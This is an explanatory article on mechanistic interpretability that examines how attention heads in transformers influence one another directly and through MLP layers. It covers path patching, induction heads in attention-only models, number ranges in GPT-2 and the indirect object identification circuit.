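# Attention heads that compose through MLP layers in transformers

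## Two kinds of route between attention heads

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a score called a logit for every token that could come next. Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers do most of this computation. A head carries information from one token position to another, while an MLP layer transforms the information at a single position. Every layer of the transformer contains both, so a head in layer 9 receives input that earlier heads and MLP layers have already changed. Two heads compose when the earlier one alters what the later one does.

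Much of the early progress in mechanistic interpretability came from studying circuits made only of attention heads. But a standard transformer also has an MLP layer after each attention layer, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that these MLP layers hold two thirds of the model's parameters. An early head can therefore affect a later one in two ways. The later head can read the early head's output directly, or it can read the output of the MLP layers between them, which the early head's output has changed.

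### The parts of a transformer

At every token position, a transformer maintains a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for the token (many models add a second vector for the token's position). Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. A later component can cancel what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats both heads and single MLP neurons as units that add to one shared space. This additivity lets researchers trace one component's output into another's input. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into logits.

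An attention head chooses which positions to read from, and it copies something from them. To choose, the head multiplies the stream at the current position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the stream at each position so far by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of a query and a key is an attention score, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights are the attention pattern, which the model computes afresh for each input. To copy, the head multiplies the stream at each position by $W_V$ to get a value, averages the values using the attention pattern as weights, and multiplies the result by $W_O$ to get what it writes. Elhage and colleagues condense all this into two expressions:

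$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j \qquad\quad A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight with which position $i$ reads from position $j$. The four matrices occur only in pairs. The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, governs where the head reads, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, governs what it copies. The softmax is the only nonlinear step. If an experimenter records the attention pattern in one run and reuses it in another, the head's output in the second run is a linear function of its input.

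A head also typically works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, whereas the residual stream has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Two heads can easily use separate parts of the stream and never interact, so claiming that a given pair composes requires evidence.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes MLP layers as computing within the current token's residual stream, while attention heads move information across streams. An MLP layer consists of neurons, usually four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, passes it through a nonlinear activation function $\sigma$, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Many models use GeLU, roughly a smoothed version of $\max(0, z)$, which is close to zero for negative inputs and close to the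 input itself for large positive ones.

### Q-, K- and V-composition

A head reads the residual stream through $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and an earlier head's output can enter through any of them. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) defines each case in one line, following Elhage and colleagues.

In Q-composition, an earlier head changes a later head's query, which changes where the later head attends. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. It found heads that write information about the repeated name, John, at the last token. That information enters the queries of later heads, which attend to Mary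 more than to John and copy her name to the output.

In K-composition, the earlier head changes the later head's keys, which determine how well each position matches a query. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. One head copies information about each token to the next position, so the residual stream at "Potter" now contains information about "Harry". A later head's query from the second "Harry" matches the key at "Potter", so the head attends there and raises the score of "Potter" as the next token.

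In V-composition, the earlier head changes what the later head moves but not where it attends. If two heads each attend to the previous token, and the later one copies what the earlier one wrote, information moves two positions. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Q- and K-composition cannot be reduced this way, because the earlier head changes the later head's attention pattern, which is computed through a softmax.

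Adhikari's models have no MLP layers, so their residual stream is just the sum of the embeddings and head outputs. Whatever one head writes stays in that sum unaltered until another head reads it. MLP layers complicate this.

### Splitting the influence in two

Call the earlier head the sender and the later one the receiver. An experimenter runs a model on an original prompt, then changes the sender's output at one token position, for instance to the output it has on a different prompt, and keeps all other heads at their original outputs. Since every component adds to the stream, the change in the receiver's input at that position is a sum:

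$$\Delta x_{\mathrm{receiver}} \;=\; \Delta s \;+\; \sum_{m} \bigl(\, \mathrm{MLP}_m(x'_m) - \mathrm{MLP}_m(x_m) \,\bigr)$$

$\Delta s$ is the sender's new output minus its original output. The index $m$ runs over the MLP layers between the two heads, and $x_m$ and $x'_m$ are the residual streams that MLP layer $m$ reads before and after the change. The term $\Delta s$ is the direct route, the part of the sender's influence that reaches the receiver through the residual stream alone. The sum is the MLP-mediated route, the part that reaches the receiver through changes in the MLP layers' outputs.

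If the sender is in layer 7 of GPT-2 small and the receiver is in layer 9, MLP layers 7 and 8 lie between them. The input to MLP layer 8 contains both $\Delta s$ and the resulting change in MLP layer 7's output, so the sum also covers influence that passes through several MLP layers in a row. As *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes, GPT-J runs the attention and MLP parts of each layer in parallel, so a sender there cannot affect the MLP in its own layer. Most models also apply layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters each component, and the equation describes the stream before that rescaling.

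The weight matrices show how the direct route works. The sender writes to the stream through its $W_O$, and the receiver computes its keys, for example, from the stream with its own $W_K$. The product of the receiver's $W_K$ and the sender's $W_O$ is therefore a fixed matrix that converts what the sender moved into a change in the receiver's keys. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. The prompt determines how much the sender writes and what it copies, but it doesn't change the conversion, so composition scores can measure the size of these products without running the model.

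The MLP-mediated route resists the same treatment because of a single step. Let $r$ be the weights with which a neuron reads the stream and $w$ the vector it writes. When the sender's output changes, the neuron's contribution to the receiver's input changes by

$$w \,\bigl(\, \sigma(r \cdot x') - \sigma(r \cdot x) \,\bigr)$$

The weights determine how far the sender's change moves the neuron's input (for the first MLP layer after the sender it is $r \cdot \Delta s$) and how the receiver responds to $w$, but they do not determine the difference in parentheses. The same change in input can switch a silent neuron on, raise an active one further, or leave a silent one silent, depending on $r \cdot x$, to which every other component and the token have contributed. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that, because of the GeLU, one cannot linearise through MLP layers as one can through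 attention layers.

### Patching, freezing and recomputing

Researchers therefore measure the mediated route by intervening on a running model. The basic method is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations, then run it on the Colosseum prompt and replace a chosen activation, such as one head's output, with the saved value. If the model's output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Researchers often measure the shift as a change in logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a given wrong one.

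Patching a head in this plain way lets the change spread to every later component, so it measures the head's total effect without showing which later components transmitted it. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, component A may affect output C only through component B, or it may affect C directly while B, which also reads from A, boosts or dampens the signal. Distinguishing these cases requires path patching, which replaces a component's output only along chosen routes.

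Freezing a component means holding it at its output on the original prompt even though its input has changed, while recomputing it lets it respond to the change. To isolate one sender and one receiver, an experimenter freezes the other heads, since the influence would otherwise also travel through them. The MLP layers can be either frozen or recomputed. If the experimenter freezes them, every difference in the equation's sum is zero and only $\Delta s$ reaches the receiver. If the experimenter recomputes them, the receiver gets both the direct and the MLP-mediated parts, and that run alone is not enough to determine how large each one was.

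Papers differ on whether they recompute or freeze the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues, who introduced path patching, recompute them and still use the word "direct" for every path that avoids other attention heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) first describes the method with all later components except the receiver fixed, then adds that in practice the MLP layers were free to respond, as in the earlier work on GPT-2 small. *APP* (2025), a method for speeding up the search, adopts Wang and colleagues' procedure as the standard one. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) describes freezing all non-targeted activations, which taken literally includes the MLP layers. So "direct effect" can mean $\Delta s$ in one paper and $\Delta s$ plus the whole sum in another, and the two numbers are not comparable.

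A cleaner option is to treat MLP layers as parts of a path in their own right. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), the path from attention layer 10 through MLP layer 10 to the logits is one object, and the path that continues through MLP layer 11 is another. The experimenter can patch either or both. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, put this in general form with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, in which each layer adds its output to its input. They write the network so that every path from input to output gets its own copy of the input:

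$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\bigl(f_0(x_3) + x_2\bigr) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four copies are equal, this is the ordinary network. Let $f_0$ be the sender, $f_1$ the MLP layer, and the output the receiver's input. Changing only $x_1$ to the other prompt's input sends the sender's change along the direct route, which is equivalent to freezing the MLP layer. Changing only $x_3$ sends it along the MLP-mediated route. Changing both is equivalent to recomputing the MLP layer.

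### A worked example

A residual stream with three coordinates is enough to show how far the two conventions can differ. The stream starts at $(1, 0, 0)$. The sender writes $(0, 1, 0)$ on the original prompt and nothing on the other prompt. The MLP layer between the heads has one neuron, which computes $\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$ and writes four times that value to the third coordinate. The receiver reads $0.5\,x_2 + x_3$.

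On the original prompt, the stream after the sender is $(1, 1, 0)$. The neuron computes $1 + 1 - 1.5 = 0.5$ and writes 2, so the stream becomes $(1, 1, 2)$ and the receiver reads $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$.

Now the experimenter removes the sender's contribution by patching in its output from the other prompt. With the MLP layer recomputed, the neuron's weighted sum is $1 + 0 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so its output is 0. The stream at the receiver is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the receiver reads 0. Removing the sender has therefore lowered the receiver's reading by 2.5.

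With the MLP layer frozen, the neuron still writes 2 although its input has changed. The stream is $(1, 0, 2)$, and the receiver reads 2, a drop of only 0.5. The direct route accounts for this 0.5 and the MLP-mediated route for the remaining 2.0, or 80% of the effect. Freezing the MLP layer would therefore make the connection between these two heads look weak, at one-fifth of the strength measured when the layer is recomputed.

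The result changes if the stream begins at $(0, 0, 0)$ with the same weights. The sender's output brings the neuron's weighted sum to only $0 + 1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the neuron stays off. The receiver reads 0.5 with the sender's contribution and 0 without it. Removing the sender therefore causes the same 0.5 drop in the receiver's reading whether the neuron is frozen or recomputed, and the neuron mediates none of the effect. If the stream begins at $(2, 0, 0)$ instead, the neuron is active with or without the sender and transmits the sender's full contribution.

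| Stream begins at | Reading with the sender | Cost of removing it, MLP recomputed | Cost of removing it, MLP frozen | Share mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 80% |
| (2, 0, 0) | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 89% |

The frozen column is constant because it equals the sender's output times the receiver's weight of 0.5 on the second coordinate, so it can be computed in advance from the weights. The weights give only a range for the mediated effect. The neuron's reading weight of 1 on the second coordinate, its factor of 4 and the receiver's weight of 1 on the third coordinate multiply to 4, so the effect must lie between 0 and 4. Its exact value depends on the first coordinate, which the sender does not write to.

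The neuron here works much like an AND gate, so the direction of patching matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that activates only when both words are present raises the score of "Prize". In the arithmetic above, suppose the original prompt begins at $(1, 0, 0)$ and the other prompt at $(0, 0, 0)$. Patching the other prompt's sender output into the original run lowers the result by 2.5. Patching the original sender output into the other run raises it by only 0.5, because the neuron still lacks its second input. Both results are correct, since the first patch tests whether the sender's output is necessary in the original context and the second tests whether it is sufficient in the other.

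The receiver in the example above reads the stream linearly, so the direct and mediated effects add up exactly. In a trained model, queries and keys pass through a softmax and the receiver's output passes through further layers, so the logit difference lost with MLP layers frozen and the extra loss with them recomputed need not correspond to two separable quantities. Freezing also puts the model in a state that neither prompt produces. The stream $(1, 0, 2)$ contains the neuron's response to a signal that is no longer there. Recomputing the MLP layers avoids this inconsistency but merges the effects of the two routes.

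### What the example leaves open for trained models

Toy arithmetic cannot show how much of the composition between heads in trained models passes through MLP layers. In the example, the share ranges from 0% to 89% as one coordinate changes, so any figure for a real pair of heads applies only to particular prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note more generally that patching does not support claims about behaviour outside the prompts in the experiment. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues go further and include the dataset in the definition of the behaviour under study.

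It is also unclear whether anyone can describe the mediated routes in a way that holds for every input. The most developed attempt uses transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Each transcoder feature has one fixed vector that determines what activates it and another that determines what it writes. The neuron in the example also has two such vectors, $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 4)$, and knowing both only limits the mediated effect to between 0 and 4. Transcoder features in a real model may narrow that range for all prompts, or an analyst may still have to check which features are active on each prompt.

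## Induction heads in a model with no MLP layers

In a model without MLP layers, the mediated term in the equation for the receiver's input is always zero. If the model also has only two layers of attention, a first-layer head cannot influence a second-layer head through a third head, because heads in the same layer run in parallel. The first head can then affect the second only directly, through the residual stream. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied such a model and measured how well the simplest account of its induction circuit fits. Their results give a baseline for larger models, because whatever the account misses here cannot be due to MLP layers.

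### The induction mechanism

Given only the token "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" or "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it is much more confident in "athan". This is called induction. When the text contains [A][B] and then [A] again, the model predicts [B].

The simplest explanation, from Elhage and colleagues, is the K-composition shown above with "Harry Potter". A previous-token head in an earlier layer records at [B] that the preceding token was [A]. The induction head, in a later layer, uses the second [A] as its query, so it attends to [B] and copies it.

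In this account, the induction head's keys come from the previous-token head, while its queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, so only the keys involve composition between heads.

Induction heads do not need MLP layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer with two layers and one head per layer that learns induction on a synthetic labelling task. The paper leaves out MLP layers as neither necessary nor useful. A model trained on ordinary text has more heads and more to predict, so it may not use this minimal mechanism.

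### Hypotheses as sets of paths

The path patching procedure of Wang and colleagues tests one sender head against a chosen set of receivers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalise it so that a hypothesis can contain any number of paths from input to output. The hypothesis is a claim that these "important" paths account for a behaviour on a particular dataset and that all other paths can be ignored.

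To test the claim, they expand the network so that every path has its own copy of the input, as in the four-copy formula above. The important paths receive the original prompt, $x_r$, and the unimportant paths receive another prompt, $x_c$. For the two-layer network, suppose the hypothesis is that only the path from the input straight to $f_1$ matters. The test then computes

$$G(x_c, x_c, x_r, x_c) = f_1\bigl(f_0(x_c) + x_r\bigr) + f_0(x_c) + x_c$$

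If the hypothesis is right, this should be close to the output on $x_r$ alone.

All the unimportant paths receive the same $x_c$, partly because paths can cancel. If $f_0$ roughly erases something the residual stream also carries forward, each path matters when patched alone, but together they contribute almost nothing. Feeding them two different prompts would break the cancellation and make an irrelevant pair look important.

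The score for a hypothesis $H$ starts from its average unexplained effect (AUE):

$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c)}\bigl[\,\delta\bigl(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $G_H$ is the network run with the unimportant paths patched, and $\delta$ measures how far two outputs differ. The average total effect (ATE) is the AUE when no path counts as important. The proportion explained is $1 - \mathrm{AUE}/\mathrm{ATE}$. It is 100% if patching the unimportant paths never changes the measured output, 0% if the hypothesis does only as well as treating every path as unimportant, and negative if it does worse.

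For induction, $\delta$ is the absolute difference in loss at each token, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The absolute value makes this a strict measure, because an increase in loss on one token can't cancel a decrease on another.

### How much the minimal account explains

The model has two layers of eight heads and no MLP layers, and was trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. It supplies position information to queries and keys but not to values, so that information stays out of the residual stream. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues inspected the attention patterns and identified head 0.0 (layer 0, head 0) as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads.

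They then ran the model on 100,000 passages of 300 tokens that it had not seen in training. The baseline hypothesis is that only the paths through heads 1.5 and 1.6 are unimportant. Patching those paths with other text changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, and the results below are percentages of this change.

After the "Call Me Maybe" lyric "I missed you so bad I missed you so", the model correctly predicts "bad". The minimal hypothesis allows one path into the induction heads' queries, from the second "so", and one into their values, from "bad". It allows 13 into their keys, because the previous-token head may read from any token up to "bad". Under this hypothesis, everything the induction heads contribute comes through these 15 paths.

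| Paths counted as important | Value | Query | Key | Query and key | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | – | 28.2% |
| Adding other layer-0 heads that read the same token | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 52.5% | 48.6% |
| Adding a window of three recent tokens | – | – | – | 59.5% | 55.2% |
| Adding repetition without matching | – | – | – | – | 73.5% |

When the experimenters restricted one of the induction heads' three inputs to its minimal paths and left the other two intact, the standard account explained between about half and two thirds of the heads' effect. When they restricted all three at once, it explained 28.2%. The unexplained part, more than 70%, cannot come from MLP layers because the model has none.

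### What the minimal account missed

Further head-to-head composition explained much of the gap. Several layer-0 heads attend substantially to their own position and so add a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream. The induction heads can adapt to read this copy as well as the original embedding. Counting these routes raised the value score from 64.1% to 86.2% and the query score from 48.7% to 72.6%.

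The key score rose only slightly, from 53.5% in the paper's second table (53.3% in its first) to 55.8%. This suggested the keys also contain information from further back. Head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token, but others, particularly 0.6, attend to several recent tokens. The induction heads could therefore match two tokens in a row, predicting [B] after [A1][A2] if [A1][A2][B] appeared earlier. Extending the queries and keys to a window of three tokens, the shortest that worked well, raised the combined score to 55.2%.

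For the last refinement, the researchers looked for individual tokens where the patched model's loss differed from the original's. The patched model's loss was higher on words such as "Newport" that had appeared earlier in the text. They propose that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning that it attends to earlier tokens in proportion to how likely they are to recur, whether or not the current token matches anything. Adding the paths needed for parroting brought the score to 73.5%. Part of the original shortfall therefore arose because the hypothesis described only induction, while the heads were also doing something else.

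*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reached a similar result with a less strict test on a model with the same design and head numbers. It used only tokens after which induction tends to be helpful, and it measured average loss, so errors in opposite directions could cancel. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on other random text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the minimal account recovered 35% of the difference. Restricting only the values recovered 90%, only the keys 79%, and only the queries 51%.

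With all three inputs restricted together, the refined versions recovered between 62% and 91%, but the best score came from a less specific claim that left the previous-token head and three other layer-0 heads unmodified when forming queries and keys. Those three heads mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token. The previous-token head also doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, it attends from "ve" to "I", skipping the apostrophe.

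Redundant heads can also complicate the simple account of induction in models without MLP layers. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only models to label images from examples in the prompt. They found three previous-token heads feeding several induction heads in a many-to-many pattern. Accuracy stayed at about 98% when they removed the strongest induction head, and also when they removed all second-layer heads except that one. Removing a single head can therefore make a connection look unimportant when other heads are compensating for the loss. They also observed V-composition, which the minimal account leaves out.

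### Gaps in larger models

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the induction mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and MLPs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists induction separately from five behaviours for which earlier research had found an end-to-end circuit. The attention-only results show why subtracting the direct effect between heads cannot establish that MLP layers cause the extra complexity. If a direct route from one head to another explains half of an effect in GPT-2, the rest could pass through MLP layers, but it could also pass through other heads, come from longer matches or belong to a different behaviour of the same head. Evidence for MLP mediation has to come from intervening on paths that contain an MLP layer.

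Knocking out heads does not supply that evidence, because it removes their direct and MLP-mediated influence together. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, a language model with MLP layers, cut its accuracy on synthetic induction from 4.05% to zero, while removing a matched random set left it at 4.40%. This supports the view that induction in Pythia depends on previous-token heads, though accuracy was very low to begin with. In OLMoE, another of the models tested, removing the previous-token heads cut accuracy from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing the random set cut it to 1.30%, so most of the drop was not specific to previous-token heads.

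*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) grouped GPT-2 small's heads by how strongly their weights connect them. Removing the group that contains all five known induction heads eliminated 94.7% of the model's copying from context. This is evidence that the group's heads are jointly necessary, but it doesn't show how one head's output reaches another.

### Number ranges in GPT-2

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also applied path patching to GPT-2, which has MLP layers. The prompts had the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N running from 0 to 100. The model tends to complete the range with a number somewhat larger than N, with a bias towards round numbers, especially when N is round. The researchers wanted to know which heads use the value of N.

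A separate experiment tested each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Each experiment marked all paths through that head as unimportant and everything else, including every MLP layer, as important. The counterfactual prompt contained a different number, and the score was the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities moved. Marking a single head this way is equivalent to plain activation patching, so the score is the head's total effect, including any effect through later MLP layers.

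Adding heads to the hypothesis one at a time, in order of this score, recovered 72.8% of the loss with only heads 9.1 and 8.8, and 98.0% with eight heads. The hypothesis does not cover the MLP layers. An MLP layer cannot move information between positions, so N can affect the prediction at the hyphen only through some head. Once that information arrives, MLP layers can process it in any way without lowering the percentage recovered. The 98.0% therefore shows which heads are enough to bring in the number, given all of GPT-2's MLP layers, but does not separate direct from MLP-mediated influence.

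A set of components can also be sufficient to explain a behaviour without including every component that contributes to it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by majority vote among identical components. Any set containing a majority explains the outcome perfectly, although the others contribute too. The remaining 136 heads could likewise contribute even though the eight are sufficient.

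Swapping in a different number implicated fewer heads than adding random noise to the number's embedding, a method called causal tracing. Corrupting the input to head 5.6 with noise lowered the probability that the completion was a number from 88.1% to 82.5%, while patching in a different number left it at 88.0%. Head 6.1 behaved similarly. The researchers speculate that both heads help signal that the token before the hyphen is a number, which stays true when one number replaces another.

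*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* examined a closely related behaviour, treating the MLP layers as explicit nodes. Its prompts, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", call for an end year later than the start year. MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 made the largest direct contributions to the logits. Tracing backwards from these showed that MLP layer 9 relies on head 9.1, and MLP layer 8 on six heads, including 8.8. Heads 9.1 and 8.8 are the two that recovered most of the loss on number ranges. The tasks differ, so the overlap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the heads fetching the number and the MLP layers working out which continuations are larger. On the year task, the most important paths run from heads through MLP layers to the output. Neither experiment on GPT-2 isolates whether MLP layers also carry influence from one head to another.

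## Indirect object identification, with MLPs left free to respond

The experiments on number ranges and years in GPT-2 small traced the effects of heads on the output. Indirect object identification (IOI), the "Mary and John" task, is a better case for seeing how heads influence other heads in the same model. Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit for it in which groups of heads feed one another in sequence, with at least one MLP layer between each group and the next.

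### The task and the chain of heads

An IOI prompt names two people in its first clause and repeats one of them, the subject, in its second. The correct completion is the other name, the indirect object. Wang and colleagues built prompts from 15 templates and filled them with names, places and objects that GPT-2 reads as single tokens. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference between the two names was 3.56, which corresponds to a probability for the indirect object about 35 times the subject's.

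In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", previous-token heads start the chain by copying information about the first "John" to the token after it. Induction heads at the second "John" use the copied information to attend to that token, while duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Both groups write a signal at the second "John" that the name has already occurred and roughly where.

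S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then carry this signal to the last token. Their attention from that token to the second "John" averages 0.51. The signal enters the queries of the name movers, three heads that attend to earlier names and copy them to the output, and causes them to attend mostly to "Mary".

The chain uses all three kinds of composition. Previous-token heads affect the induction heads' keys, induction and duplicate-token heads mainly affect the S-inhibition heads' values, and S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries. The fourth column below counts the MLP layers between each sender group and its receivers, including the one in the sender's own layer.

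| Sender group | Heads | Receivers | MLP layers between | Circuit's logit difference without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Induction heads | 1 to 4 | 1.31 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S-inhibition heads | 4 to 8 | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S-inhibition heads | 1 to 3 | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Name movers 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 1 to 3 | 0.24 |

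The last column comes from knockouts within the circuit. The complete circuit has a logit difference of about 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues knocked out only heads when they tested the circuit, so the 87% measures how well its 26 heads do with all 12 MLP layers available to them.

Besides the groups in the table and the name movers, the circuit includes two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10), which lower the score of the name they attend to, and eight backup name movers. The backups do little until an experimenter knocks out the regular name movers, and then they take over the copying. Knocking out all three regular name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

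The S-inhibition heads' output carries two signals. One concerns which name to avoid and the other concerns which position to avoid. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' output with their output on altered prompts, for instance with the two names in the first clause swapped. The results fit a simple sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\mathrm{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\mathrm{tok}}$$

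$S_{\mathrm{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted name signal. The mean error is 7% of the baseline. Inverting both signals gave −3.16, so the model preferred the subject almost as strongly as it had preferred the indirect object.

Most of the effect comes from a pointer to a position, which originates with the induction and duplicate-token heads. Patching those heads with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching in different names at the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop. Induction heads normally copy the token they attend to. How their output comes to serve as a pointer is unknown, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate it. An MLP layer at the second "John" could convert the output into a form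 that the S-inhibition heads read, or the S-inhibition heads could read it directly.

If the account is right that the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the indirect object as well should confuse the model. As predicted, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses cut the logit difference to 1.23, and the model preferred the subject 23% of the time. Adding the same kind of sentence about the subject left the logit difference at 3.64. The S-inhibition heads also attend to the second mention of the indirect object in these prompts, a behavior the original analysis does not cover.

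### The path patching algorithm

Wang and colleagues found each link by working backwards from the logits. They looked for heads that affect the output, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. Each test uses an original prompt, in which one of two names appears twice, and a counterfactual prompt from the same template, in which three unrelated random names fill those three positions. The counterfactual keeps the grammar but no longer has a right answer.

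In this example, head 8.10 is the sender and the query of name mover 9.9 at the last token is the receiver. The test takes four runs of the model.

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store every activation.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, with head 8.10 set to its counterfactual output and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Let every MLP layer and layer normalisation compute from the stream as it now stands. Save the query that head 9.9 would form from this stream, without letting the head act on it.
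4. Run it on the original prompt once more, changing only head 9.9's query to the saved one. Let everything after it respond, and record the logit difference.

The importance of the path from sender to receiver is the average fall in logit difference from the ordinary run to the fourth run, over more than 200 pairs of prompts. In the experiments on name movers, the receiver is the queries of all three heads, which the fourth run changes together.

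MLP layers respond at two stages. In the third run, MLP layer 8 responds between the sender and the receiver, so the saved query combines head 8.10's own change with the resulting change in MLP layer 8's output, and the algorithm doesn't store the two separately. In the fourth run, MLP layers respond after the receiver has changed. This is part of the measurement, since a name mover's change of attention has to reach the logits somehow.

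Leaving the MLPs free suited Wang and colleagues, who wanted to know which heads matter and in what order. Only heads move information between positions, so any chain that brings a name from one token to another has to consist of heads. When we trace that chain, we can treat an MLP layer between two heads as part of the connection between them.

The published effects are therefore ambiguous. If duplicate-token head 0.1 has a strong effect on the S-inhibition heads, its output could stay in the residual stream unaltered for seven or eight layers, or several MLP layers could rewrite it along the way, leaving little that the S-inhibition heads can use directly. The same ambiguity applies to the name movers, whose "direct" effect on the logits includes the responses of the last MLP layers (layers 9, 10 and 11 for head 9.9).

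### What the MLP knockouts show

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues knocked out each MLP layer in turn, replacing its output with an average over counterfactual prompts. Knocking out layer 0, the first in the model, reversed the sign of the logit difference, while no other single layer had much effect. Knocking out layers 1 to 11 together gave a logit difference of −1.1, about as low as knocking out layer 0 alone. At −1.1, the subject is roughly three times as probable as the indirect object. They left closer study of the MLPs' role to future work.

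The joint result shows that at least some of MLP layers 1 to 11 in GPT-2 small produce output that varies with the prompt and that IOI needs, so the attention heads do not perform the task by themselves.

But knocking out an MLP layer removes everything it contributes, and the layer mediates between heads only when it passes on an earlier head's signal. It may also be transforming information about the token at its own position, or adding directly to the logits once the last head has run.

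A variant of the earlier three-coordinate example shows the difference. There, the stream began at $(1, 0, 0)$, the sender wrote $(0, 1, 0)$, and a neuron computing $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$ mediated 80% of the sender's effect. Suppose we replace that neuron with one that computes $\max(0,\, x_1 - 0.5)$ and writes the same vector. The new neuron still outputs 0.5 and adds 2 to the third coordinate, and the receiver still reads 2.5. Setting either neuron's output to zero lowers the reading by 2. But the new neuron's output does not depend on the sender, so removing the sender lowers the reading by only 0.5, whether the neuron is frozen or recomputed. Knocking out the neuron therefore gives the same result in both networks, although the neuron mediates 80% of the sender's effect in the first and none of it in the second.

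The small effects of removing single MLP layers are also hard to interpret. They are weak evidence against the idea that a whole link of the chain has to pass through one later MLP layer. For instance, MLP layer 8 is the only one between the S-inhibition heads in layer 8 and the name movers in layer 9. If those heads could reach the name movers only through it, removing it should hurt performance. However, the heads in layer 7 might make up for the loss, and the backup name movers show that this model does compensate for missing parts. Wang and colleagues would have taken the three name movers for minor components if they had judged them by the 5% drop alone.

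Knocking out eleven layers at once has the opposite weakness. It puts the model far from any state it reaches on real text, which changes each head's input in many ways. The negative sign plausibly arises because the subject appears twice in the prompt, and a model that copies names without the inhibition signal might favour it. The knockout does not show whether the signal was missing or was present but unreadable to the name movers.

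### Why the first MLP layer is different

From layer 1 onwards, heads read a name from a residual stream that contains the name's embedding, the outputs of the layer-0 heads and the output of MLP layer 0. During training, these heads could adapt their queries, keys and values to this combination, and they did not need to be able to work from the embedding alone.

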